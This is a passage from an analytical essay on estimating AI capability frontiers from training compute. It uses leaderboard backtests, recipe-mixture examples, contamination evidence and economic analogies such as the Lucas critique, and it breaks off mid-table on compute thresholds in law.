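The gap between the columns also varies by benchmark. It is 33 points on MATH Level 5 and 29 on IFEval, but only 11 on GPQA. On the first two, pre-training compute is a poor predictor of a particular model's score.

### Testing the frontier on later models

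A frontier is useful for planning only if it also holds for future models, so Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the frontier to each of the first three periods and checked it against the next, which gives three tests for each benchmark.

Each check covers only the range of compute that both periods share. The tests therefore show whether the frontier holds over time at compute budgets developers had already used, but not whether it can predict the results of a much larger training run. Many base models also appear in several periods, so much of what changes between periods is post-training.

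Three alternatives were fitted for comparison. One ignores compute and gives all models the same frontier level. Another groups models with similar compute and gives each group its own level. The third, an I-spline, is a flexible curve built from pieces that never fall as compute increases. Coverage is the share of models at or below the frontier, and the target is 98 percent. The coverage error in the table is the average distance, in percentage points, between each group's coverage and that target. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks and the three pairs of periods.

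| Method | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period | Pinball loss, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level for all models | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.0062 |
| Separate level for each group | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.0050 |
| I-spline | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.0049 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.0049 |

The separate levels fit best on the period used to estimate them but do worse than both curves on the next period, a typical sign of overfitting. The sigmoid has only four parameters and does about as well as the more flexible I-spline, so there is little reason to use a more complicated shape. Compared with an estimate that ignores compute, the sigmoid lowers the coverage error on later models from 3.6 to 2.2 points and the pinball loss by about a fifth.

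Zhang and colleagues report that the coverage error on later models stays below 2 percentage points on four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR). The frontier keeps moving up on MATH Level 5, while on IFEval it moved mainly in the first test.

### What "within 2 percent" allows

The target leaves only 2 percent of models above the frontier, so coverage that is 2 points too low, at 96 percent, doubles that share to 4 percent. Coverage can't exceed 100 percent, so it can be at most 2 points too high, and a frontier that is far too high never fails this test.

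A flat line at a score of 100 percent would have full coverage on every benchmark and in every period. Its coverage error would be 2.0 points, better than the sigmoid's 2.2, even though the line would be useless for planning. If models score 40 percent on average, the line's pinball loss is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's. Pinball loss is therefore the safer measure for comparing methods.

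Running the released code on the leaderboard data shows whether each benchmark has more or fewer models above the frontier than intended. The table gives the percentage of models above the frontier, averaged over the three tests, and the target is 2%.

| Benchmark | Above the frontier, fitted period | Above the frontier, next period |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| MUSR | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| BBH | 0.3 | 0.8 |
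| MMLU-Pro | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| IFEval | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.4 | 5.1 |

All four stable benchmarks pass because their estimated frontiers are too high. In the period used for fitting, far fewer than 2 percent of models exceed them, as expected from the smoothed loss. In the next period, the share above the frontier is two to four times as large. Some increase is normal, since any curve fits its own data better than new data. But attainable performance on these benchmarks may also have risen a little, and the estimated frontiers are high enough that such a rise would not have caused a failure.

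The results for separate compute groups look much the same. The three tests on the four stable benchmarks produce 72 combinations of benchmark and compute group, and in 47 of them no later model was above the frontier. Small groups provide little evidence either way. In a group of 30 independent models, a perfectly placed frontier would have no model above it 55 percent of the time, and a single model above it would put coverage 1.3 percentage points below target. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model are not independent either, so the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests.

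An average can also hide shares far above the target. In the first test, 8.7 percent of all later models exceeded the IFEval frontier, but in the group with the most compute 13.5 percent did, nearly seven times the target. The overall share was 2.8 percent in the second test and only 0.1 percent in the third, so the evidence that the IFEval frontier moved comes mostly from one of the three tests.

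The difference between the two groups of benchmarks does seem to come from change over time. With models in their actual periods, average coverage on later models is 3.9 points lower for MATH Level 5 and IFEval than for the other four benchmarks. Assigning models to periods at random reduces that difference to 0.9 points.

The additional models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves provide another check. The frontiers fitted to the leaderboard generally stayed above these models' best scores, and most of the exceptions were on MATH Level 5. This supports using the frontiers as upper limits, but it can't show that they are at the right height, because a frontier set too high would also pass.

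The frontier's stability also depends on the benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first version of the leaderboard, which used older tests, the frontiers on several of them rose sharply between the first and second periods. By the third period they had all levelled off, and only MMLU still showed a clear increase with compute. The other tests were by then too easy or, Zhang and colleagues suspect, severely contaminated by test material in the training data.

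### Fewer evaluations for the same curve

Testing thousands of models takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate the frontier from fewer of them. They assume that the computation needed to test a model is proportional to its number of parameters. Their method first fits a rough curve to a few models, including some at the extremes of compute. It then adds whichever model most reduces the expected uncertainty of the frontier relative to the computation needed to test it, with a bonus for models in sparsely covered compute groups. The method chooses each model using only its compute and size, so the model doesn't have to be tested first.

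With about 20 percent of the full testing cost, this gives nearly the same frontiers as the complete data. For GPQA and MUSR, 5 percent is enough. The average error on later models falls quickly at first, then levels off between 20 and 50 percent of the cost.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

The scores of the official base models often fall as compute rises, while the fitted frontier for post-trained models does not. The method requires this frontier to rise or stay level, but the requirement seems to worsen the fit only slightly. Fitting a separate level to each compute group, with levels free to fall as compute rises, gives a pinball loss within the same period that is less than 2 percent lower than the sigmoid's.

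The scores probably fall because the base models come from different families and years. An older, larger model may have seen less text that resembles the tests than a newer, smaller one. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, additional training on the test task largely removed such differences, and post-training could have a similar effect here.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far each base model falls below the post-trained frontier at the same compute, and how much the best post-trained version of that model improves on it. By both measures, the gains from post-training are large on IFEval and MATH Level 5 and much smaller on the other four benchmarks, across the whole range of compute. This agrees with the wide gap between the median and 98th-percentile scores on the same two benchmarks. The choice of post-training affects instruction-following and mathematics scores much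 more than, for example, scores on PhD-level science questions.

The size of these gains is less certain than their order, because each gain is measured from a base model to its best descendant. This relies on a maximum, the statistic Zhang and colleagues rejected for the frontier itself. A base model with hundreds of fine-tuned versions will show a larger gain than one with ten, even if all the fine-tuners are equally skilled.

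The six frontiers are also not independent evidence about compute, because three principal components explain about 95 percent of the variation in scores, and the frontiers fitted to the second and third are almost flat. The upward slopes on the separate benchmarks may therefore mostly reflect one general ability that the tests share.

### Changing the compute variable

Zhang and colleagues also estimated frontiers using the number of parameters in place of FLOPs. These frontiers estimate what a model of a given size can attain, regardless of how much text it was trained on, and they are largely similar to the ones for compute. On MUSR, larger base models do not clearly outperform smaller ones, but the scores of post-trained models rise clearly with size. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models may have more potential for multi-step reasoning, even when their base versions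 score about the same.

The similarity is unsurprising, because developers often train all models in a family on the same number of tokens. Within such a family, compute is proportional to size, so the choice of axis affects only the position of one family relative to another. Someone who knows only a model's size can therefore still make a rough estimate of attainable performance. But the leaderboard data contain little evidence that the frontier depends on training FLOPs rather than parameters.

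Closed models from the leading companies, most of which used far more compute than the leaderboard models, are a harder test of the method. In Epoch AI's data on models of roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOPs, the frontier on GPQA Diamond rises clearly with compute. The sigmoid again fits almost as well as the I-spline, with a loss of 0.0054 compared with 0.0053. On two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and a set of practice problems for the AIME competition, the scores of such models show no gain from more pre-training compute. The fitted curve is flat on both tests, but it is not allowed to slope down, so it would also be flat if scores fell with compute.

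These comparisons include far fewer models than the leaderboard does, and outsiders estimated the compute for many of them. The flat result for mathematics is still plausible, because reasoning training and longer answers can raise mathematics scores substantially without adding to a model's pre-training FLOPs.

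## How do changes in data and architecture enter a compute-only frontier?

At any level of compute, released models follow many recipes, and each recipe produces its own spread of scores. Let w_k(C) be the share of models at compute C that follow recipe k, and let F_k(s | C) be the share of those models that score s or less. Among all models at that compute, the share that score s or less is then a mixture:

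F(s | C) = Σ_k w_k(C) · F_k(s | C)

At the frontier q(C), the 98th percentile, 2 percent of models score higher:

Σ_k w_k(C) · [1 − F_k(q | C)] = 0.02

A better data mix or architecture changes F_k, and w_k changes as more developers adopt it. Either change can move the frontier while compute stays the same.

Suppose an old recipe scores 0.40 on average and a new one scores 0.55 at the same compute. Scores under each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows what happens as developers switch to the new recipe while both recipes stay the same.

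| Share of models using the new recipe | Average score | 98th percentile | Models above the original frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 42% |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 83% |

At 5 percent adoption, the exact frontier is 0.564. About 39 percent of the new recipe's models score higher than that. They make up 1.95 percent of all models, and old-recipe models above the frontier add 0.05 percent, for a total of 2 percent. The first 5 percent of adopters raise the frontier by 6 points and the average by less than 1, while the last 50 percent raise the frontier by less than 2 points and the average by 7.5.

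The shares also vary with compute, so adoption can change the frontier's slope as well as its height. If only developers with large budgets use the better recipe, the frontier rises more steeply with compute than it would under either recipe alone. Architecture can also shift a model along the compute axis if an analyst counts all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only the active ones.

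### Detecting a shift

Zhang and colleagues do not model recipes separately. They expect that a new kind of recipe or architecture would push too many models above the old curve in their tests on later periods, and that the curve would then need refitting.

That happened on MATH Level 5. The share of models above the previous period's frontier was 7.0, 3.2 and 5.1 percent in the three tests, compared with a target of 2 percent. Different kinds of change could produce the average of 5.1 percent. In the example above, 5.1 percent of models would exceed the original frontier if every model improved by 2 points, or if 4 percent of developers adopted the new recipe and nobody else improved. The new frontier would be about 0.52 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. The pinball loss helps distinguish these cases because it also depends on how far models lie above the curve.

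The largest deviations on the leaderboard occur in a few groups with medium to high compute. This pattern fits better with an improvement in particular base models, or in how people fine-tune them, than with a small improvement everywhere.

### The 13-billion-parameter frontier

To follow the frontier over a longer period, Zhang and colleagues combined the leaderboard with the newer models that they had tested themselves. They fitted a model with size and time as inputs:

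logit(q) = α + β·x + φ(t) + δ·g(t) + θ·x·g(t)

Here q is the 98th percentile of scores, x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and φ(t) is a smooth trend over time. The indicator g(t) is 0 before a cutoff date and 1 after it. The effect of size is therefore β in the early period and β + θ in the late one.

| Estimate | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier for 13 billion parameters, earliest date | 0.15 | 0.03 |
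| Frontier for 13 billion parameters, latest date | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Effect of size, early period | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Effect of size, late period | 0.47 | 0.76 |

These increases partly reflect greater compute, because the model holds parameters fixed and lets training tokens grow. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that raises training compute from 1.4 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. With the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues measured, this tenfold increase would account for a bit over two fifths of the rise on MMLU-Pro. The estimate is rough because their slope describes average scores, not the frontier.

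A 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 13 trillion tokens uses about 10²⁴ FLOPs. With data up to March 2025, the leaderboard frontier at that budget was 54 percent on MATH Level 5 and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro. The latest values in the size-time model, at similar compute, are 94 and 52 percent, respectively. Because the two methods differ, the 4-point gap on MMLU-Pro means little, but the 40-point gap on MATH Level 5 is too large for the difference in method to explain. Much of the rise in mathematics therefore seems to have come from something other than pre-training compute.

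Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models have nearly reached the top score on MATH Level 5, while larger models keep their advantage on MMLU-Pro. However, the effect of size on MATH Level 5, measured in log-odds, tripled and ended up larger than on MMLU-Pro. Size adds few points on MATH Level 5 because a score of 94 percent leaves little room for improvement. At the latest values for 13-billion-parameter models, the same proportional increase in size adds 2.7 times as many points on MMLU-Pro as on MATH Level 5.

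The early estimates are less reliable. A size effect of zero on MMLU-Pro would mean that the best large models were no better than the best small ones, which is hard to believe. The estimate probably reflects a small and mixed set of early models.

In a summary for general readers, Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in mathematics to better training methods. The frontier alone cannot show whether the rise came from better methods, more mathematical text, longer answers or leaked test questions. The team tested for leakage on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Using 90 leading models, they predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. The difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). All 90 models came out after MATH-500,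 so the test could not detect leakage of the older problems, which might have affected every model.

### Old and new base models

Zhang and colleagues divided the models released after the leaderboard closed into those built on families already on it and those built on new families, to test whether better pre-training or better post-training had moved the frontier. Better pre-training should produce gains mainly in new base models, whereas better post-training should also lift later fine-tuned versions of old base models above the frontier.

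On most benchmarks, neither group clearly exceeded the leaderboard frontier. On MATH Level 5, the frontier advanced mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise at low compute. Several models, apparently from the new families, scored far above the old curve.

Results for old families are the more informative half of this comparison, because their pre-training cannot have changed. If their frontier rises, the cause must be work done after pre-training. Part of the improvement may still come from another model's pre-training, since fine-tuners can use answers from a newer, stronger model. If the frontier does not rise, post-training may have stopped improving, or skilled fine-tuners may have moved to newer base models.

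A rise among new families is harder to interpret, because pre-training and post-training usually change together in a new family. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), for example, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scores 6 points higher on MATH than Qwen2-7B (49.8 vs. 43.5). After each model's own post-training, the gap is 23 points (75.5 vs. 52.9). For Qwen2.5, the team had both enlarged the pre-training corpus and added worked mathematical solutions to post-training.

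Subtracting the old families' gain from the new families' gain would isolate the effect of pre-training only if the same post-training helped both equally. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found unequal gains when they gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen improved substantially, while Llama gained little overall and got worse on GSM8K. Llama tended to state an answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

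Wang and colleagues then changed only the data. They trained copies of the Llama model on 20 billion tokens from different mathematical web corpora, and applied the same reinforcement learning to each. Reinforcement learning led to large gains for the copy trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro but only marginal ones for the copy trained on FineMath-4plus, although the copies had differed only slightly beforehand. When trained for longer, on 200 billion tokens and then another 20 billion, the Llama models reached the level of Qwen2.5 models of the same size. These 220 billion tokens are about 1 percent of the number used to pre-train Qwen2.5.

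This experiment is direct evidence that data affects what post-training can achieve. It also shows why the effects of data and post-training are hard to separate on a frontier. If an analyst assigns these retrained models only the compute of their Llama base model, as is done for other derived models in the leaderboard data, the effect of 220 billion tokens of new text looks like better post-training of an old model family.

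The newly tested models also differ from those on the leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues chose them mostly by likes on Hugging Face and added some recent releases from well-known laboratories. Of the 1,346 models in their breakdown by family, only 171 belong to the new base models it names (Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3-3B), and another 124 fall under "others". The evidence about new families therefore comes from fairly few models, many of them small.

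### Compute nearly identifies the family

To separate the effect of a family's recipe from that of its compute, an analyst needs to compare different families at the same compute and the same family at different levels of compute. Ruan and colleagues make the second comparison when they fit a separate line for each family. A pooled frontier also needs the first, because if only one base model was trained at a given level of compute, an analyst cannot tell from the data whether its scores reflect its compute or its recipe.

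The leaderboard has little such overlap. In each period, only 9 to 18 base models have at least ten fine-tuned versions. The Qwen2.5 family quickly came to dominate this group, as the table shows. The high-compute column uses nominal model sizes and published token counts.

| Period | Qwen2.5's share of these versions | Its share above 10²⁴ FLOPs | All models above the previous MATH frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
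| Up to June 2024 | 0% | 0% | – |
| July to September 2024 | 4% | 0% | 7.0% |
| October to December 2024 | 31% | 80% | 3.2% |
| January to March 2025 | 41% | 100% | 5.1% |

In the last period, the only base model above 10²⁴ FLOPs with at least ten versions is Qwen2.5-14B, which has 185. Base models with fewer versions may also have influenced the curve, but its estimate of what a budget of this size could attain in early 2025 depends largely on Qwen2.5-14B. The earlier models at this level were mostly built on Llama and Qwen2 models with 70 billion parameters or more, so the model families at the high-compute end of the frontier changed within a few months.

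The adoption of Qwen2.5 does not explain the whole movement in mathematics. The largest share of models above the old frontier came in the summer of 2024, when Qwen2.5 had only just appeared. When Qwen2.5's share rose from 4 to 31 percent, the share of models above the frontier was the smallest of the three. Llama 3.1 8B, which was also new, may have contributed to the first shift, since it accounted for a quarter of the summer's versions and has the same pre-training compute as Llama 3 8B.

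Architecture varies even less than model family. All 26 base models with at least ten versions in some period are dense transformers. The leaderboard frontiers therefore give almost no evidence about mixtures of experts or recurrent models, and the stability of these frontiers cannot show that architecture is unimportant.

### Two models with the same compute

Several model families overlap at around 7 × 10²³ FLOPs. Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 70B all used close to that much training compute, although Llama 2 70B has ten times the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on a tenth of the tokens.

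Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B make the better comparison because they are similar in size and design. Qwen2.5-7B is a dense transformer with common refinements such as rotary position encoding and SwiGLU. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes a standard dense transformer and attributes the gains over earlier Llama models mainly to better data and larger scale. The table gives base-model scores from *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* and includes the older Qwen2-7B for comparison.

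| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 15 | 7 | 18 |
| Pre-training FLOPs | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| MATH | 20.5 | 43.5 | 49.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.3 | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 33.5 | 51.2 | 57.9 |
| BBH | 57.7 | 62.3 | 70.4 |
| GPQA | 25.8 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.4 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 82.1 | 80.7 | 80.2 |

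Qwen2.5-7B leads by 29 points on MATH and about 10 on MMLU-Pro. At Mertens and colleagues' slope, its 5 percent advantage in compute would account for less than half a point on MMLU-Pro. The whole gap on that test, corrected for guessing, is equivalent to about four times the compute. Qwen2-7B also beats Llama 3 8B on every test in the table except HellaSwag, with about 40 percent of the compute.

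The reversal on HellaSwag shows that a single quality score, such as q in the simple model above, can't fully describe a recipe. The Qwen Team reduced the share of web text about shopping, social media and entertainment, and increased the share about science and technology. This change may have raised scores on some tests and slightly lowered them on others.

Meta's final mix was already about 25 percent mathematical and reasoning text and 17 percent code, so the difference in data is not simply a matter of more mathematics. The Qwen Team reused data from its specialised mathematics and programming models and had 72-billion-parameter models generate additional text. The 7.6 × 10²³ FLOPs exclude the compute used to generate that text and to train the 72-billion-parameter models, so the two models being compared match in pre-training compute but not necessarily in total compute.

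Some of the lead in mathematics may also come from memorized test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 21.2 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8 percent. On LiveMathBench, a test released after both models, neither completed any problems. The Qwen Team had removed training passages that overlapped heavily with test questions, but some test problems evidently remained in the training data.

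These figures do not show how many points to subtract for leaked problems. A model that can reproduce a problem may also be able to solve it, and a model may have memorized a solution even if it cannot reproduce the problem's exact wording. Leaked mathematics problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two models, because one also leads on tests such as BBH and MMLU-Pro.

Training on text that resembles a test can also raise scores even when no test questions have leaked. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that adding the GSM8K and MATH training problems at the end of pre-training improved Meta's 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH, but barely improved the 405-billion-parameter model. The same change in data can therefore raise the frontier at one level of compute and leave it nearly unchanged at another.

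### What can hide in a stable frontier

When a frontier stays in place, no much better recipe became common enough at those levels of compute, during that period, to push many models above it. Recipes may still have improved, and may still matter, because one model family can replace another below the frontier without moving it. For example, Qwen2.5-7B beats Llama 3 8B by about 10 points on MMLU-Pro, but both base models score well below the frontier of 56 percent at the slightly larger budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs.

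A new recipe can also be too rare to move the frontier much. In the example with two recipes, suppose that 1 percent of models use a new recipe and answer every question correctly. The 98th percentile would rise only from 0.50 to 0.52, because the other 1 percent of models above the frontier must use the old recipe. A frontier at the 98th percentile fully reflects a breakthrough only after more than 2 percent of models use it.

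Changes can also offset each other. Suppose every serious developer in the example improves by 2 points, while weak hobbyist models, all far below the frontier, grow from none to 59 percent of all models. The 98th percentile would not move, so an analyst would see a stable frontier despite the serious developers' progress.

The leaderboard tests could miss even more progress because the fitted curves on the four stable benchmarks are too high. With the spread of scores in the example, a curve that only 0.3 percent of models exceed would be 3.4 points above the true 98th percentile. Every model could then improve by 5 points before 4 percent of them exceeded the curve, which is the most that a coverage error of 2 points allows. Each test also compares a period only with the previous one, so several small rises could each go undetected and still add up.

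Finally, much of the pre-training stayed the same throughout the tests. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were among the common base models in all four periods, and Llama 3 8B accounted for 18 percent of the versions in the last period. For models built on these two, a stable frontier mostly reflects how much fine-tuning could improve base models whose pre-training data and architecture were already fixed.

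## When is a description of the frontier enough without an explanation?

A developer that will use the same methods as its competitors can plan from the capability frontier without knowing what produces it. Suppose it has a compute budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs and needs a model that answers half of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. At that budget the estimated frontier is 56 percent and the median is 41 percent, so the target is within reach but requires a model that scores above the median. This is true whether the best models score well because of their data, architecture or fine-tuning.

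Zhang and colleagues make this case for their method, and state explicitly that compute is not the only driver of performance. They present the frontier as an empirical envelope that depends on the post-training methods, data and tests in use when the models appeared. Such a description is also easy to check, since anyone can compare it with the models released over the next few months.

### From past results to a new training run

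Zhang and colleagues state a goal that goes beyond description. They define prescriptive scaling as training a model from scratch, within a given number of FLOPs, to reach a target score. That definition is about what would happen if someone trained a new model, but the data show what existing developers achieved with the budgets they chose.

Let Y(c) be the score that one particular developer's model would get if the developer set its compute to c. The planner needs the first of these quantities, and the leaderboard provides the second:

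98th percentile of Y(c)

98th percentile of Y among models whose developers chose C = c

The two are equal if the planner's recipe is in effect a random draw from the recipes behind the existing models at that compute, and those recipes work equally well for the planner. A company that has grown along with the industry and trains on the same public corpora may come close to meeting these conditions. A government laboratory that suddenly receives ten times its usual compute probably does not, because it would have a leading developer's compute without its data or experience.

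The assumption is easier to accept for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. In early 2025 the frontier above 10²⁴ FLOPs depended largely on versions of Qwen2.5-14B. Anyone could download that base model, so the frontier was a fair guide to what a skilled fine-tuner might achieve with it. A developer starting from scratch with the same compute would not have had the Qwen Team's corpus or the larger models that generated part of it.

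Economists have long estimated frontiers from the results of existing organisations. In *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978) proposed a way to compare organisations, such as schools, that turn several inputs into several outputs. They define an organisation's efficiency as its weighted outputs divided by its weighted inputs. Each organisation is given the weights that make its own ratio highest, provided that no organisation in the group gets a ratio above 1 with those weights. With one input and one output, efficiency is the organisation's output per unit of input divided by the highest output per unit of input in the group.

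Charnes and colleagues contrast their efficiency measure with the one used in engineering, where a furnace's efficiency is the heat it yields divided by the maximum heat its fuel could release. An engineer who knows that maximum can separate the limits of the technology from the operator's skill. In empirical economics, they say, the maximum is usually unknown, so an analyst can measure only "relative efficiency", by comparing an organisation with the others observed. The compute frontier is relative in this sense. A model 10 points below it may have a badly chosen recipe, or its developer may have lacked a data set or a teacher model that others had.

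Charnes and colleagues also distinguish what a programme could do if managed efficiently from what it will do if its managers stay as efficient as they have been. The 98th percentile is suited to predicting the first, and the median to predicting the second. On MATH Level 5, the two percentiles differ by 33 points at 10²⁴ FLOPs, so a planner has to decide which one applies.

### The Lucas critique

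A fitted relationship may also change because somebody acts on it. In the early 1970s, economists used statistical models that forecast well to simulate the effects of new policies. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that good forecasts did not justify this use. One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, which in simplified form gives

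output = normal output + k · (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation averages 2 percent for many years, so that expected inflation is constant and output in the data rises by k for each extra point of inflation. A government might use that line to justify 5 percent inflation. But suppliers would come to expect 5 percent, the gap between actual and expected inflation would average zero again, and output would return to normal. The line described the old data correctly and would have kept forecasting well if the policy had not changed.

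Lucas also observed that forecasters kept their models accurate by adjusting an equation whenever its recent predictions were consistently too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend refitting the frontier when too many new models exceed it. Refitting keeps the description current, but it does not show how the frontier would respond if compute budgets began to change for a new reason.

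The parallel has a limit, because Lucas's argument concerns relationships that result from people's decisions. In a footnote, he treats shifts in production functions due to new technology as a separate source of drift. Developers' expectations cannot change how far the loss falls when a fixed recipe gets more compute, because that depends on the technology. But the link between compute and recipe quality, d in the simple model, does result from decisions. If developers expected compute to stop growing, they would probably put more money and staff into data and methods, so a value of d estimated while budgets were growing might no longer hold.

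### If compute stops growing

Gundlach and colleagues cite figures showing that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues' historical study implies that compute efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives effective compute, the amount that the old methods would have needed for the same result. It grew about 11.5-fold a year (4.1 × 2.8).

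At least two formulas for efficiency fit that history. With t as the number of years and C as compute relative to the starting year, they are

efficiency = 2.8^t (it comes with time)

efficiency = C^0.73 (it comes from scale)

Because 4.1^0.73 is 2.8, the formulas agree in every year in which the leading models' compute grows 4.1-fold, so we can't use frontier scores from such years to tell which formula is right. The formulas disagree when compute grows at a different rate. The table shows their results for effective compute after three years, as a multiple of its starting level.

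| Growth in compute per year | If efficiency comes with time | If efficiency comes from scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold, as before | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2.02-fold, half the rate on a logarithmic scale | 180 | 39 |
| None | 22 | 1 |

At Mertens and colleagues' slope, 22 times the effective compute would raise a score from 50 percent to about 74 percent. If efficiency comes only from scale, the score would stay at 50 percent.

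Patel and Han found that new methods made training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which are below the frontier, more efficient by an average factor of 1.57 a year. The pure scale formula, in which efficiency depends only on the size of a model's own training run, is therefore wrong. However, experiments have also found gains that grow with the size of the run.

Progress could still depend on compute in another way, because developers use compute to search for better recipes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write this as

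dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A higher β means that further improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. While E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth of E halves, so does the growth of A. If E stops growing, the equation implies that efficiency keeps improving, but at an ever slower rate.

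A training recipe found through experiments helps small models as well as large ones. Improvement at a fixed training budget, such as Patel and Han measured, could therefore come either with time or from experiments. Separating the two explanations would require data from a period when experimental compute did not grow steadily over time.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the equation to the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They combine the equation with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. On that path, agents would reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

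Their empirical check supports only part of this argument. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, estimating many of the time horizons from benchmark scores. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope on compute explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. This is evidence that the time horizon rises as a power of compute when the recipe is fixed. It cannot show where better recipes come from, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with a constant slope would pass the same check.

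They also assume that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits the search for better methods. If labour matters too and keeps growing, perhaps because AI systems do more of the research, efficiency growth would slow less than compute growth. In the extreme case, which their assumption excludes, AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more compute.

Mertens and colleagues expect that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth slows. In their regression, progress shared by all developers added 0.7 to the log-odds between the first and last periods. If shared progress comes simply with the passage of time, another 0.7 would follow over a similar period even with no growth in compute. If it depends on experiments that keep growing, the gain would be smaller. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations because its coefficients are the same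 in both cases.

Gundlach and colleagues also infer that limits on energy, chips or permitted training runs could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, because small trials can miss improvements that appear only at large scale.

### Forecasting from dates and from compute

Forecasters who expect past trends to continue do not have to choose between these accounts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six ways to predict the scores of the best models, using 38 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. The input was either the release date or training compute, adjusted to the amount that a run with the Chinchilla balance of parameters and tokens would need to reach the same loss.

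Two of the methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly from the input. The other four first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, then predict the score from that measure. The measure is either the first principal component of benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one.

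To backtest the methods, Pimpale and colleagues divided the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
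|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecasts start from the release date, although Pimpale and colleagues see no inherent reason for it to affect performance. They suspect that it stands in for both more compute and better algorithms. When they predicted the scores of all the models, including those below the frontier, directly from each variable, the date did worst, with an error of 14.6 points compared with 10.2 for compute. Developers release large and small models at the same time, so the date is a poor guide to any single model's score. The best score available at each date has followed a much steadier trend.

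The samples are small, and some test periods lasted only two months. The two columns probably cover somewhat different models, because a model can be on the frontier for its date without being on the frontier for its compute. The backtests are reasonable evidence about forecasts a few months ahead. They don't show how accurate the forecasts would be if compute stopped growing, because a method that uses only the date gives the same forecast either way.

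Pimpale and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer dates, since developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. They used the date and the Elo rating to forecast January 2026 results on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The forecast was 54 percent for models in a simple software set-up and 87 percent for models in the best set-ups anyone had built. The 33-point difference depends on how people use a model, which can't be determined from its date or training compute.

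### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny before anyone has tested them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that places developers under more scrutiny when a quantity, such as training compute, exceeds a fixed value. It describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

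| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
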